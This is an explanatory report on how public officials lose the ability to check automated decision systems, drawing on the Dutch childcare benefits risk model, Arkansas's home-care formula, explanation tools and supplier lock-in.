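# Techno-capture and techno-blindness: how officials lose the ability to check automated systems

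## What it means to check an automated decision, and how the ability is lost

Public bodies in many countries use software to help decide who receives a benefit, whom to investigate for fraud, and whose application staff will read first. Here, an *automated system* is any software that makes, recommends or informs an official decision, whether it uses fixed rules, a statistical model or generative AI. Officials remain answerable for the result. If a pensioner loses a pension by mistake, the minister has to explain it to parliament, whether a clerk or a program did the calculation.

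The arrangement works only while someone on the official side can tell a right output from a wrong one. *Techno-blindness* occurs when officials who are formally in charge of an automated system don't understand it well enough to notice its errors. *Techno-capture* occurs when the system, its supplier or the few people who run it come to steer the arrangements that should govern it. Both can happen by accident and can also serve someone's interests.

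### The systems and the officials

The oldest kind of automated system applies rules that people wrote in advance, such as refusing a claim if income exceeds a set figure. Such a program can be easy to explain and still go badly wrong, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did when it calculated welfare debts by spreading people's yearly income evenly over fortnights.

A statistical model gets its rules from data. Developers give a learning program thousands of past cases with known outcomes. The program finds which features went with which outcome, gives each a weight, and applies the weights to new cases, usually to produce a score. Courts in the United States use a proprietary score in bail and sentencing to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, cites it as an example of bias because the news organisation ProPublica had reported that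 it was biased against black defendants. Other systems only sort cases, as in Canada's algorithmic triage of visa applications, the subject of *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), but the sorting can still matter a good deal to applicants.

Generative AI composes text on request, and the same request may produce different text the next time. One public example comes from the Research Excellence Framework, which grades research at British universities and steers public money to them. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) cites a national study from 2025 which found that institutions had adopted generative AI for the exercise unevenly and largely without rules. No body could see the pattern across the sector.

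Several officials are involved in any such system. The *caseworker* handles the individual's file and usually signs the letter. A manager sets the caseworker's targets and decides how much time a file may take. The buyer writes the contract with the supplier, often years before anyone complains. An auditor later checks whether the system worked, and the minister answers for it in public. Kennedy (2016), in *E-regulation and the rule of law*, describes how software can move discretion from the people who decide single cases to those who design and write the software, and to top management. The caseworker still signs the letter, but code that the caseworker has never seen may have determined the decision.

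Most automated systems in the public sector inform human decisions rather than replace them. Busuioc calls such decisions "mixed" and argues that examining one requires looking at both how the system reached its output and what the official then did with it. Even a complete explanation of the model would not show how the official used its output.

### Accountability, and the check that it depends on

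Busuioc adopts the public administration scholar Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, such as an agency or a private provider, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, such as a court, a parliamentary committee or an ombudsman, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The process has three phases. The forum first needs *information* about what the actor did. It then needs an *explanation*, because a record of conduct does not justify the conduct. Finally, there must be some possibility of *consequences* for the actor, whether a sanction or redress for the people harmed. Openness alone is therefore not enough, because an agency can publish everything about a system and never have to defend it to anyone.

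Officials can explain only what they understand. If the agency's staff don't know why the system flagged a family, they can tell the committee that summons them only that it did. Accountability to outsiders therefore depends on an *effective check* inside the agency, which is an official's ability to see how the system produced an output, judge whether it is right, and change it if it is wrong.

An official needs five things to check an automated decision effectively: information, access, skill, independent judgement and a motive to look. A caseworker whose screen shows a red flag on a housing benefit claim, for example, needs all five to check the flag. This report uses the five conditions to organise the subject, and they do not come from a statute or an earlier author.

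*Information* means that a usable account exists of what data the system took in and how it produced the flag. Sometimes there is no such account, for reasons that range from trade secrecy to the mathematics of the model. *Access* means that the caseworker can read that account and correct the result. A caseworker lacks access if a complete log sits on a supplier's server but the contract gives no right to read it, or if they can see what went wrong but the screen has no button for overruling the flag.

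*Skill* is easy to underrate, because the sums look simple. Suppose that 20 claims in 1,000 are fraudulent. The system flags 16 of the 20, and it also flags 5 per cent of the 980 honest claims, which makes 49. Of the 65 people with a red flag, 16 have done something wrong, or about one in four. A caseworker who has heard that the system "catches 80 per cent of fraud" may well read each flag as 80 per cent certain. (The figures are invented, but the trap is common wherever the thing sought is rare.)

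*Independent judgement* is the capacity to reach a view that does not simply start from the system's output. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) examines two habits that get in the way. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it to be wrong, and *selective adherence* is the tendency to follow the machine mainly when it fits what the official already believes. The official also needs evidence that the system did not create. Busuioc gives the example of crime prediction. If a model wrongly marks a district as high-crime, the police send more patrols there and make more arrests, which go back into the data as apparent proof that the model was right. Even a conscientious officer who compares the predictions with arrest records will then find that they agree, although the original prediction was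 wrong.

Officials also need a *motive to look*. A caseworker whose manager counts closed files has a reason to accept the flag and move on, and a manager who championed the system has a stronger reason to do so.

Each of the five conditions is necessary, which explains much of the disappointment with remedies that supply only one. Publishing a model's source code provides information but not skill. Training provides skill, which is of little use without access. An agency can divide the conditions among several people, and large agencies must, because the caseworker knows the claimant and an analyst knows the model. The decision can then be checked only if those two talk to each other and one of them can act on what they find.

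### Blindness and capture, by accident and by design

"Techno-capture" and "techno-blindness" are not settled terms, and neither has a known first use. Researchers more often write about *opacity* (when people who use a system or are subject to it cannot find out how it reaches its outputs), lack of capacity, vendor dependence, or regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts into serving the industry it regulates. Huyskes, in *The Machinery of Government*, uses a related phrase, "institutional black-boxing". "Capture" has several uses. Baykurt (2024), writing on corporate capture, describes technology companies that moved from friendly relations with public agencies to claiming a stake in governance. Nai Lee Kalema uses "algorithmic governance as capture" in discussing DOGE, the Trump administration's programme to streamline the US federal government. The closest wording to "techno-capture"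 may be in *Digital procurement governance*, where the procurement scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells warns that decision-makers can be "captured by techno hype".

Techno-capture and techno-blindness are distinct failures. A captured agency may fully understand its system but be unable to change it. A blind agency may not know that anything needs changing, even if it has every legal power over the system. Each failure can be intentional or unintentional, which gives four cases.

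| | Accidental | Intended |
|---|---|---|
| **Techno-capture** | A new case-management program moves choices from caseworkers to its developers, and nobody planned the transfer. | A supplier designs a service so that the agency cannot run it alone. |
| **Techno-blindness** | Staff use a photo-matching tool without realising that it contains face recognition. | Managers choose not to collect error figures that would oblige them to act. |

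Accidental failures are easier to document. *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (2019) draws on earlier research by Young and colleagues, who found that lay observers, "including professionals who should know", often fail to recognise that a system is algorithmic. Others know that there is an algorithm but not where it is used. An official in either position will not think to ask for an error rate, even if nobody has hidden anything.

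Intention is harder to show. For *Gov-tech as capture*, Baykurt interviewed founders and chief technology officers of American firms that rebuild public digital services, and the paper describes how such firms turn public data into a commodity and foster dependence on their systems. That is good evidence of a business model, but it does not prove that a given firm set out to trap a given agency. SCDI's *When justice is blind to algorithms* (2024) reports a case study of a public school administration where routinely ignoring a system's adverse effects helped to make the system opaque. This behaviour is hard to classify as either techno-capture or techno-blindness, because people can ignore a harm that they never understood or one that would be expensive to understand, and the two look much the same from outside.

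Techno-blindness can also lead to techno-capture. Sanchez-Graells attributes part of governments' over-optimism about digital technology to their limited ability to understand it, and says this leads to "naïve or captured" policymaking. Officials who cannot judge a product themselves have to rely on someone who can, often the seller.

### Is an opaque system always a bad bargain?

So far we have assumed that officials *ought* to understand the systems they use. The best-known argument for this is in the philosopher John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). "Algocracy" is his neutral term for a system of governance in which algorithms organise the data behind decisions, and so structure and limit what the people in the system can do.

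Danaher separates two worries that people tend to run together. The *hiddenness* concern is that governments collect and use personal data covertly, and it belongs to the debate on privacy. The *opacity* concern is that the basis of a decision lies beyond human understanding, and it would remain even if everyone had consented to every use of their data. His argument concerns opacity, and he models it on one by the political philosopher David Estlund about rule by experts, or "epistocracy". If some outcomes are better than others, and some people know better than the rest how to reach them, it can seem to follow that those people should decide. Estlund resists the conclusion on the ground that people must be able to understand and accept the reasons for which others coerce them. Danaher puts algorithms in the experts' place:

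1. A public decision procedure is legitimate only if it allows people to take part in it and to comprehend it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems narrows the room for both.
3. So growing reliance on such systems threatens legitimacy.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses. In some of them, software assigned each item to whatever shelf had space, so unrelated goods sat side by side. The method wasted less, and workers knew what it was for, but they couldn't find anything without directions from the software. He fears that public administration will come to depend on software in the same way, through small steps that are each sensible on their own.

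Danaher argues that to treat people as moral equals when it coerces them, the state must let them scrutinise the factors that count against them, though not every detail of the code. Telling taxpayers only that a program picks out likely evaders is therefore not enough. He thinks governments could in principle insist on intelligible systems, but trade secrets and official secrecy stand in the way, even programmers often cannot explain a machine-learning model's results, and any new program is built on many older ones. He also doubts that human review would help much. Reviewers cannot check a system that no one can interpret, and if specialists can interpret it, citizens and courts will have to take their word for it, which replaces the threat of algocracy (rule by algorithm) with the older threat of epistocracy (rule by experts).

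Even so, he does not want to dismantle these systems. Tax authorities are short of staff, and software can find patterns of evasion that no inspector would see. Careful design might also remove some of the bias that human officials bring to profiling. He considers human review, enhancement of human abilities, citizens' own monitoring devices and personal AI assistants as possible accommodations. He doubts that any of them would be enough alone, though he allows that some combination might be, and he ends somewhat pessimistic.

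Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, accepts part of this and strengthens it. A government cannot call a system comprehensible just because a citizen could in principle learn to read it, just as a city cannot claim to have consulted the public if people could reach the meeting only by helicopter. The burden of learning falls hardest on the poor, who are often the people such systems judge.

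Chomanski replies by turning from the citizen to the official. He asks us to imagine a queen who judges criminal cases and, like real judges, is somewhat biased and easily distracted. She acquires an adviser who never explains her advice. Independent auditors find that the queen judges more accurately with the adviser than without, and later that the adviser alone is more accurate still, so the queen starts to defer whenever they disagree. Chomanski thinks we should welcome each step. He cites experiments in which people decided more accurately with machine advice than without it. He also argues that we lose little transparency, because research has found that judges' stated reasons are a poor guide to what moved them. In one set of bail decisions, the judges cited many individual factors but in fact followed the prosecutor's recommendation.

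This is a serious reply, and it seems to me to refute the idea that opacity alone condemns a system. (A judge's stated reason has some value even when it isn't what actually led to the decision, since an appeal court can still test it against the file and the law.) But the story depends on the auditors. They are trustworthy and independent, they know the right answers well enough to score the adviser, and the queen listens to them. Without them, she is deferring to a stranger. Techno-blindness is the condition in which nobody can establish how often a system is wrong, and for whom. If somebody can, an official may reasonably rely on the system even though nobody can follow its workings.

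*Legitimate power, illegitimate automation* argues that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with other good qualities, such as accuracy, expertise or efficiency. Improving those qualities does not establish why a particular body is entitled to decide at all.

### A transparent system and an institution able to verify it

For a long time, researchers had mostly opinions, rather than evidence, about whether public bodies have anything like the queen's auditors. *Algorithmic governance* (Danaher, Hogan and colleagues, 2017) describes a March 2016 workshop in Galway, Ireland, that collected some of those opinions systematically. The 15 participants first emailed their ideas about what stands in the way of legitimate and effective algorithmic governance, and three coders sorted the 57 ideas into 12 categories of barrier. One category was capacity among public servants and elected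 representatives, where the worries ranged from politicians' grasp of mathematics to the ability of public organisations to buy and manage information systems. Others included opacity, the legal system's capacity, and the clash between commercial and public interests.

The workshop shows that informed people already saw officials' competence as a problem separate from the opacity of the software, but it cannot show how common the problem was. Two of the organisers chose 13 of the 15 participants, and the other two participants had put themselves forward. Fourteen worked at universities at the time and one worked in industry, so no serving public servant took part in judging the capacity of public servants. Danaher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and add that a different group on a different day would have produced a different list. One of the first things the participants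 asked for was a definition of "capacity".

Engin and colleagues come closer to supplying one. Their paper sets out principles for what they call digital statecraft. Its central point, which much regulation misses, is that a system can be transparent while the institution that oversees it remains unable to verify anything. Their precedent is Basel II, the international banking rules that required large banks to disclose their internal risk models and demonstrate compliance. The banks disclosed their models, but regulators lacked the technical capacity to assess whether the models did what the banks claimed. This gap became visible only in the financial crisis of 2008.

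They therefore turn the usual list of virtues in a system into a list of things an institution must be able to do. There are six of these "ability conditions":

- *use* digital systems as instruments of government, since authority otherwise drifts to the private firms that can;
- *understand* what a system is doing and why, for which an explanation produced after the event may not be enough;
- *inspect* it, which means verifying its behaviour independently of the operator;
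- *contest* the operator's claims;
- *enforce* the rules, including by detecting evasion;
- *adapt* as the system changes.

A model can become less accurate when its input data change, even if its code has no faults, so a check that was sound at launch may be useless two years later.

The paper is conceptual. It does not measure how many governments meet the six conditions, and its comparison with banking is only an analogy. Its most useful practical claim is that the ability to check a system is first tested when a public body commissions it. A buyer who cannot specify what officials will need to inspect, or cannot evaluate the supplier's answers, has lost that ability before the system runs. Engin and colleagues see this as a different skill from technical literacy, closer to knowing what to ask of suppliers. Their claim also places much of the responsibility on the buyer, who tends to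 be left out of debates about the caseworker and the machine.

The paper says much less about what would motivate people to check outputs. It argues that a reviewer who lacks the capacity or authority to contest outputs provides only nominal oversight. But it concedes in a footnote that even a well-designed institution depends on a culture in which people are willing to contest outputs and do not defer by default, and it doesn't explain where such a culture would come from.

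## How a system's reasons disappear before they reach the official

A caseworker who is willing to contest an output still needs to know how the system reached it. Parts of the explanation exist at various stages between the law and the caseworker's screen, but people leave out much of it when they hand the work on. Sometimes one phone call would recover what is missing. In other cases nobody wrote it down, or there was never an explanation to record.

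### From the statute to the screen

Suppose a parent claims childcare benefit. (The claim and its figures are invented, but the steps resemble those of the Dutch system described below.) The *statute* entitles her to the benefit if she works, the child attends a registered centre and she pays her share of the fee. If the wording is unclear, she and the agency can argue about it before a judge.

The agency can't investigate every claim, so it adopts a *policy* of checking the ones most likely to be wrong. This replaces the question in the statute, whether this parent is entitled, with the question of how her claim compares with other people's. Once someone notices the change, any official can recover the original question by rereading the statute.

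The next step is a *specification*, which defines "wrong" for the developers in terms of data that the agency holds. An obvious choice is any past claim that a caseworker corrected, but this gives a forged invoice and a forgotten signature the same label. In *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions* (Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues, 2024), an adviser on a Dutch project asked whether a supposed hit was really a fraudster or somebody who had failed to fill in the forms properly. The old files may show which it was, and the caseworkers who corrected the claims may remember, but the developers' data will not show it.

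If the system applies fixed rules, a programmer turns the specification into *code*. *Curbing Algorithmic Kafka* (Nouws, 2026), a doctoral thesis on how public bodies design such systems, contrasts rigid code with law, which works through text and speech and so lets front-line staff fit it to a person's circumstances. The programmer must decide in advance whether a parent on sick leave "works". That decision may be recorded only in a line of code, which someone could find by reading the program alongside the statute.

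If the system uses a *trained model*, there may be no reason to find. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (De Laat, 2017) describes how a program builds a decision tree, a common type of trained model. The program splits past cases on the attribute that best separates the right claims from the wrong ones, then keeps splitting each group in the same way. Choosing the best split at each step doesn't guarantee the best tree overall. If the tree sorts parents with long journeys into one branch, it does so only because that split helped to sort the past cases.

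However, people do make choices about the training, and they have reasons for them. Fraud is rare, so a model that flags nobody will be right nearly all the time. Developers therefore count a missed fraud as worse than a false alarm. How much worse depends on how many honest parents the agency is willing to wrongly flag, and a minister might expect to be consulted about that. One developer told Dankloff and colleagues that the municipality had helped define the performance measures, but that the developer's two-person team had made the final choice.

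The model then produces a *score*. Suppose a long journey to the childcare centre adds 3 points, a recent change of hours adds 2, an irregular income adds 4 and a first claim adds 1. A parent with a long journey and changed hours scores 5, and so does a parent with an irregular income and a first claim. The score alone doesn't show which factors produced it, but anyone can work them out from the two claims and the points table, if the agency kept the version of the table that applied that day.

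The screen may not even show the number. The caseworker finds the claim in a queue for checking and may well conclude that something is wrong with it, although the system has found only that it resembles other claims.

### Three sources of opacity

In *How the machine thinks*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell separates three sources of opacity: secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the character and scale of machine-learning algorithms. Her distinction is useful because a remedy for one can leave the others in place.

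When the cause is secrecy, someone has the explanation and withholds it, so the remedy is disclosure. The harder question is who should see it. De Laat starts from the position that everyone should see everything and tests it against four objections: personal data could leak, people could game the system, companies could lose their competitive edge, and the disclosed model might be too hard to interpret to be of much use. He concludes that for now only oversight bodies should get full disclosure. Agencies also withhold the explanation from their own caseworkers, even though the first three objections are much weaker there, since caseworkers already handle the personal data and have no competing product to sell.

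Officials can overcome technical illiteracy through training or with help from a colleague who can explain the system. Disclosure and training do little about complexity, because even a developer with access to every file may be unable to follow how thousands of weights combine into one score. The agency can then choose a model that people can follow, or it can test the model's outputs, without trying to follow how it works, against cases where the right answer is known, as the auditors did for Chomanski's queen.

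From the caseworker's chair all three look the same, so it is easy to pick the wrong remedy. The best-known European case shows how.

### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Dutch state refunds part of the cost of childcare, up to 96 per cent for parents on low incomes. It pays in advance and settles up afterwards, so a family can end up owing a large sum. A division of the tax authority administers the benefit, which about 583,000 households receive. From 2011 politicians pressed the division to concentrate on fraud, and the pressure grew after a criminal group registered people from Bulgaria at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. In 2013 the division began using what it called a risk classification model.

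*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives the most detailed description of the model. Staff trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications, which produced a scorecard that assigned points to several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the childcare centre. Each month the model used the scorecard to give new claims and changes a risk score between 0 and 1, and ranked them by that score. An employee told the investigators that the 100 highest went to caseworkers for a manual check, but the division said the selection was everything above 0.8, topped up with the next highest.

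The caseworkers could not see which indicators had produced a score. By the tax authority's own written account, they did not know why the system had selected a case. A high score could delay a family's payment, and the caseworker would usually ask for documents. Parents who asked what was wrong with their claim often got no answer, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). One reason may be that the person they asked had not been told either.

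One of the indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. The division's director said that not being Dutch raised the risk score but could not by itself produce a high score. The model didn't distinguish between foreign nationalities, and it counted Dutch citizens with a second nationality as Dutch. The May 2018 scorecard gives 8 points for nationality code 1 and for missing or unknown values, and minus 1 point for code 0. Even with the scorecard, a caseworker would have needed a key to know which code meant Dutch and whether more points meant more risk.

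The indicator dropped out of the scorecard in October 2018 because a routine retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors. Nobody had ruled that it was discriminatory, and it might have stayed if it had kept predicting well.

Some of the history can't be recovered. The tax authority says it used the indicator from 2013, but it did not document any training before March 2016, so the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could confirm only the later period. Separately, an official asked in 2013 for monthly counts of applicants by nationality, to look for unusual surges. The employee concerned later deleted the queries, citing data protection rules, and only one result survived, because someone had kept a copy in their own files. When the regulator first asked, in July 2017, the tax authority replied that it held no data on the second nationality of Dutch applicants and did not select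 people for checks by nationality. Almost two years later, the director conceded that the reply had not been correct or complete.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the division had broken the law in three ways. It had kept data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities, which it did not need. It had used nationality in the risk model, although a less intrusive method was available. It had also used nationality to look for organised fraud. As the Dutch trade journal Computable reported, the regulator also judged the last two practices discriminatory and later fined the finance minister, as head of the tax authority, €2.75 million.

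Amnesty International went further and called the use of the model racial profiling. The government replied that taking citizenship into account did not make nationality a risk factor. It's hard to see the difference, since an applicant's score depended on whether they were Dutch. Amnesty also reports that, outside the model, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with that nationality. The tax authority had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, which rewarded staff for taking money back whether or not the accusation was right. A missing signature could be enough for it to reclaim everything a family had received. Families lost homes and jobs, and some broke up.

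By 31 December 2025 the compensation body had recognised 43,753 of the 69,577 parents who applied as victims, according to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2026). For about 14,740 parents, a quick first test had not established any harm, but the full assessment did, with more time, more records and the parent's own story. The scheme is deliberately generous, and by July 2026 the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2026) was answering questions in parliament about press reports of possible overcompensation.

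These are victims of the whole benefits operation, and the total includes no count of those the model selected. If the model sent caseworkers 100 claims a month from 2013 to the end of 2018, it selected about 7,200, far fewer than the number of recognised victims even if every selection was a mistake. Harsh rules and a refusal to listen caused much of the harm, and Amnesty International itself calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

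Amnesty calls the model a black box because its users could not see its workings. The term fairly describes the caseworkers' position, but it can suggest the wrong remedy. The training produced a list of indicators with points for each, and a caseworker with the list, a key and an hour's instruction could have worked out why a claim scored high. In Burrell's terms, the opacity was mostly secrecy within one organisation, and the division could have ended it by adding a panel to the screen showing the indicators and their points.

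The problem extends beyond one Dutch agency. Amnesty International's *Risk profiling systems* (2026) also covers automated profiling in Danish investigations of benefit fraud and in French residence permit applications.

### The Arkansas home-care case

Arkansas used a fixed formula, which might seem easier to check. ARChoices is a programme under Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. It pays for help with dressing, bathing and meals so that elderly and disabled people can stay at home. For decades, a nurse visited each person and decided how many hours of help they needed.

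The state had used a computerised assessment called ArPath since 2013 to decide who qualified, and in 2016 it began using ArPath to set hours as well, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. An assessor still asked the questions, but the software used the answers to place the person in a category, and the category determined the hours. KHOZ's *Lawsuit for in home care in Arkansas including Yellville woman continues* calls these categories Resource Utilization Groups. A nurse who could see that a man took twice as long as most people to move from bed to chair could not record this unless one of the questions covered it.

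About 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme faced cuts, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by a Legal Aid of Arkansas lawyer who fought the case. People with cerebral palsy, quadriplegia or multiple sclerosis lost between 20 and 50 per cent of their hours. Some lay in their own waste or developed bed sores because nobody came to turn them. The account is partisan, but its description of the scale matches local press reports.

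Two recipients, one of them a man with cerebral palsy whose parents cared for him, sued in May 2016. Seven more sued in state court in January 2017. They complained that the department had hidden the algorithm from public input and oversight, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Seven Individuals With Disabilities Continue the Legal Fight* (2017).

In 2018, the journalist Colin Lecher reported in The Verge on two errors that the litigation had brought to light. The software company that implemented the formula had used a version that did not account for diabetes problems. It had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which produced incorrect results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours. The company accepted that the cerebral palsy error was its own mistake.

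Nobody at the department had noticed the omission, probably in large part because of how the work was divided. The assessors who knew the clients didn't know the formula, the company that knew the code never met the clients, and the department received totals. A program that omits a diagnosis still runs and produces a somewhat lower number of hours, which looks like any other number of hours. A nurse's independent estimate would have exposed the gap, but the state had just stopped using nurses' estimates to set hours. The reform also cut hours for half the people on the programme, so one more client with fewer hours was no surprise.

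In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the formula until it had adopted it properly, because the state had not given adequate public notice (Associated Press, 2018). The ruling did not depend on whether the formula was right. The state then asked federal officials whether it could award hours without the algorithm. One of them answered that Arkansas could not let nurses use discretion in allocating hours, as it had before the algorithm, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. Three disabled people later sued over improper cuts, and the department agreed to pay $460,000 and promised changes, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

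### What people on such projects know about each other

In both cases the knowledge needed to catch an error existed, but it was spread among people who did not share it. Dankloff and colleagues studied this directly through 11 interviews, each about an hour long, with people who had worked on algorithms for Dutch public bodies. Ten worked on social security and one on education. The researchers coded every mention of a role, task, phase or difficulty, and counted which occurred together.

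Interviewees mentioned developers 189 times, the intended users 107 times, and the people subject to the system 22 times. They spoke most about evaluating a model (90 mentions) and least about monitoring it in use (10). These counts partly reflect what the interviewers asked and whom they asked, but the interviewees' remarks fit the same pattern. One developer said, "we don't monitor what the municipalities are doing with the results", and had trouble getting a clear answer about how the municipality would use the model.

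Managers and advisers, as well as developers, were unsure whether the public body understood the model. A manager without a technical background said, "we don't know if governments and municipalities can understand the model". An adviser on a system that produced lists for inspectors was "not sure if the inspectors fully understood why certain cases were flagged". Another manager relied on the technical team to judge error rates and bias. A third had a technical background but admitted to sometimes not understanding the bias analysis.

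An important gap in the study is that none of its interviewees took part as a caseworker or inspector. They were developers, managers and advisers, many of them also researchers. The study is good evidence that people who build these systems hand them over without knowing whether the recipients can understand them. Its evidence about what the recipients understood is second-hand, and it leaves out any criticism they might have had of the developers.

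### Do explanation tools restore sight?

Software can now explain each score, usually with a short list of the features that raised or lowered it. Such a list can help a caseworker who would otherwise see only a flag, and even a crude one would have helped in the Dutch case, but it is easy to misread.

A common method uses Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to divide a joint profit fairly. The tool measures how much the score changes when it adds one feature to those already counted, and averages that change over every order in which it could add the features. Suppose a model has two features, a long journey and a recent change of income, and the score is 10 with neither, 20 with either alone and 80 with both. Adding the journey raises the score by 10 if it is added first and by 60 if it is added second. The journey therefore gets the average, 35, and by symmetry the change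 of income also gets 35. These two values and the starting 10 add up to the full score of 80.

Without the long journey, the parent's score would fall from 80 to 20. A caseworker who sees "long journey: +35" will naturally suppose it would fall only to 45. The tool has divided up the score correctly, but this doesn't show how the score would change if one fact turned out to be wrong, which is what the caseworker wanted to know. The list can also differ depending on whether the tool compares the parent with the average applicant or with applicants in the same town.

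Other mistakes stay hidden however well the caseworker reads the list. If developers remove nationality from a model but leave in something correlated with it, such as postcode, the list will show the postcode, which looks harmless. If the training data treated forgotten signatures as fraud, the list will show which features correlate with forgotten signatures. Such a tool also explains the program as written, so it doesn't flag errors in the code. In Arkansas, where the code ignored diabetes, it would have shown diabetes contributing zero, just as it would for a diagnosis that doesn't matter. To spot the error, someone would have had to know that diabetes should count.

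A list of features can help a caseworker who has the file and knows the field, mainly by showing where to look first. If the list includes a long journey to childcare, the caseworker can ring the centre and find out that the parent works next door. Only a test can show whether people with an explanation catch more errors than people without one, and the next remedy has been tested.

### The case for readable models, and where it stops

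If explanations added afterwards can mislead, an agency could use a model that needs none. De Laat would accept some loss of accuracy for a model that people can interpret, either with help afterwards or because its designers made it readable from the start. A table of ten indicators with points attached is readable without further explanation. The caseworker can see what each fact contributed and what the score would be without it, and a lawyer can object to a single line. To find out how much accuracy it would lose, the agency can run the readable model and a less readable one on the same old cases. If the readable one misses hardly any more errors, the agency has little reason to use the other.

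Using a simple model with visible workings removes much of the complexity and shortens training, but it helps people detect errors less than one might hope. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting what it would do. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. The participants were members of the public guessing prices, not caseworkers with a file and a legal duty, so the result may not carry over. The study does show that understanding how a model works and noticing its mistakes are separate abilities.

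Readable rules also fail when nobody checks them against the facts. Australia's Robodebt scheme failed this way, although any clerk could follow its arithmetic. The Dutch tax authority had a similar rule, separate from its risk model, that nobody needed an explanation tool to understand. If the authority had labelled parents as fraudsters and they owed more than €3,000, it automatically treated them as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence. It then refused to let them repay in instalments, so they had to pay the whole sum at once. Those who owed less could apply to repay over time. Amnesty International reports that officials adopted the threshold to process thousands of requests faster and verified nothing before applying it.

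## How suppliers come to control what a public body can know and change

The Dutch tax authority owned its risk model, so its managers could have put the scorecard on the caseworkers' screens at any time. A public body that buys its system may have to ask the seller to make such a change, and the seller can refuse or charge for it. *Lock-in* is dependence on a supplier that makes it too costly or risky to change or leave. Agencies almost always become dependent unintentionally, through a series of purchasing decisions, most of which look sensible at the time.

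### From the specification to the cost of leaving

Suppose a council wants software to rank people waiting for social housing. Nobody at the council has bought such a system before, so it asks suppliers to demonstrate theirs. It bases its *specification*, the list of things the system must do, on these demonstrations. One supplier comments on the draft. The final version includes a daily ranking and a dashboard, which that supplier already sells. It omits a record of why each applicant got their place in the ranking, which the supplier doesn't sell and the council didn't think to ask for.

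American law makes this kind of supplier control more likely. Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues (2024), in *Provisioning Digital Tools and Systems for Government Use*, trace a preference for private suppliers to statutes that go back to 1979. Federal guidance lets agencies develop their own products only where they perform an "inherently governmental function". Cohen and colleagues think the preference is sensible for office furniture and personal computers, but with software that carries out policy, it means that the people who know what a system could record often work for the firms that sell it.

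The council then signs a contract with a *trade-secret clause*, which lets the supplier keep the ranking formula confidential so that competitors can't copy it. The council can see each applicant's position but not how much weight the formula gives to a medical need. *Infrastructural Capture* (Späth and Molinero Junior, 2025) points out that a government has to justify keeping such things secret, whereas a firm can routinely cite commercial confidentiality. A public function can therefore become less open simply because a company now performs it.

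The supplier also chooses the *data format*. The council legally owns its applicants' records, but only the supplier's software can read them in full. If the council wants a copy, the supplier has to write an export program, and the export may leave out the history of who changed what.

Then a court rules that the council must give more priority to people fleeing violence. The supplier quotes £40,000 and four months for the change. Corrections to errors that caseworkers find in the ranking now compete for funding with every other change, and managers come to tolerate the smaller errors. The supplier also runs the software on its own computers and installs updates overnight. If an update alters the formula, the council's tests from last year no longer apply to the system it is using.

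By the time the council thinks about leaving its supplier, switching would cost more than it saves. The council pays £400,000 a year, and a rival offers an equivalent system for £300,000. Moving would cost £600,000 to convert the records, retrain staff and run both systems side by side for a while. Over a five-year contract the council would save £500,000 and spend £600,000, so it stays. The present supplier can charge up to £120,000 a year more than the rival (the £600,000 spread over five years) before leaving saves money, and that margin grows each year as the council adds records and custom changes. The cost of moving also makes it safer for the supplier to refuse an audit, since the council can't credibly threaten to go elsewhere.

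Späth and Molinero Junior cite a US Government Accountability Office review which found that restrictive software licences raised costs and reduced choice for six federal agencies. Some licences required an agency to buy them again to use the same software in the cloud (on a provider's computers, over the internet).

The imaginary council effectively loses its ability to check the software when it signs the contract. Its poor specification made this likely, but it could still have insisted on seeing the formula before signing. Afterwards, data formats and charges for changes make errors harder to correct, and the cost of leaving takes away the council's bargaining power. The software still works, so the council may not notice what it has lost until an applicant disputes a ranking and none of its staff can explain it.

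None of this requires lobbying. Lock-in limits what one agency can do under whatever law applies to it, whereas lobbying over AI rules, which Birhane and colleagues studied in 2026, can change the law for everyone.

### The large contractors

*The political economy of digital government* (Margetts and Dunleavy, 2024) covers this dependence over the longest period. It draws on more than two decades of work with British departments and on interviews with more than 45 senior officials, technology leaders and politicians in the United States, Australia and Britain.

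From the 1980s these governments handed much of their computing, sometimes including whole computing departments, to *systems integrators*, firms such as EDS, Capgemini and Fujitsu that build and run large custom systems. British and Australian departments wrote contracts so big that only the largest firms could bid. In 2004 the British tax agency, HMRC, signed the Aspire contract with Capgemini and Fujitsu. It was worth £10 billion, eventually ran for 18 years and took up 84 per cent of the agency's technology spending.

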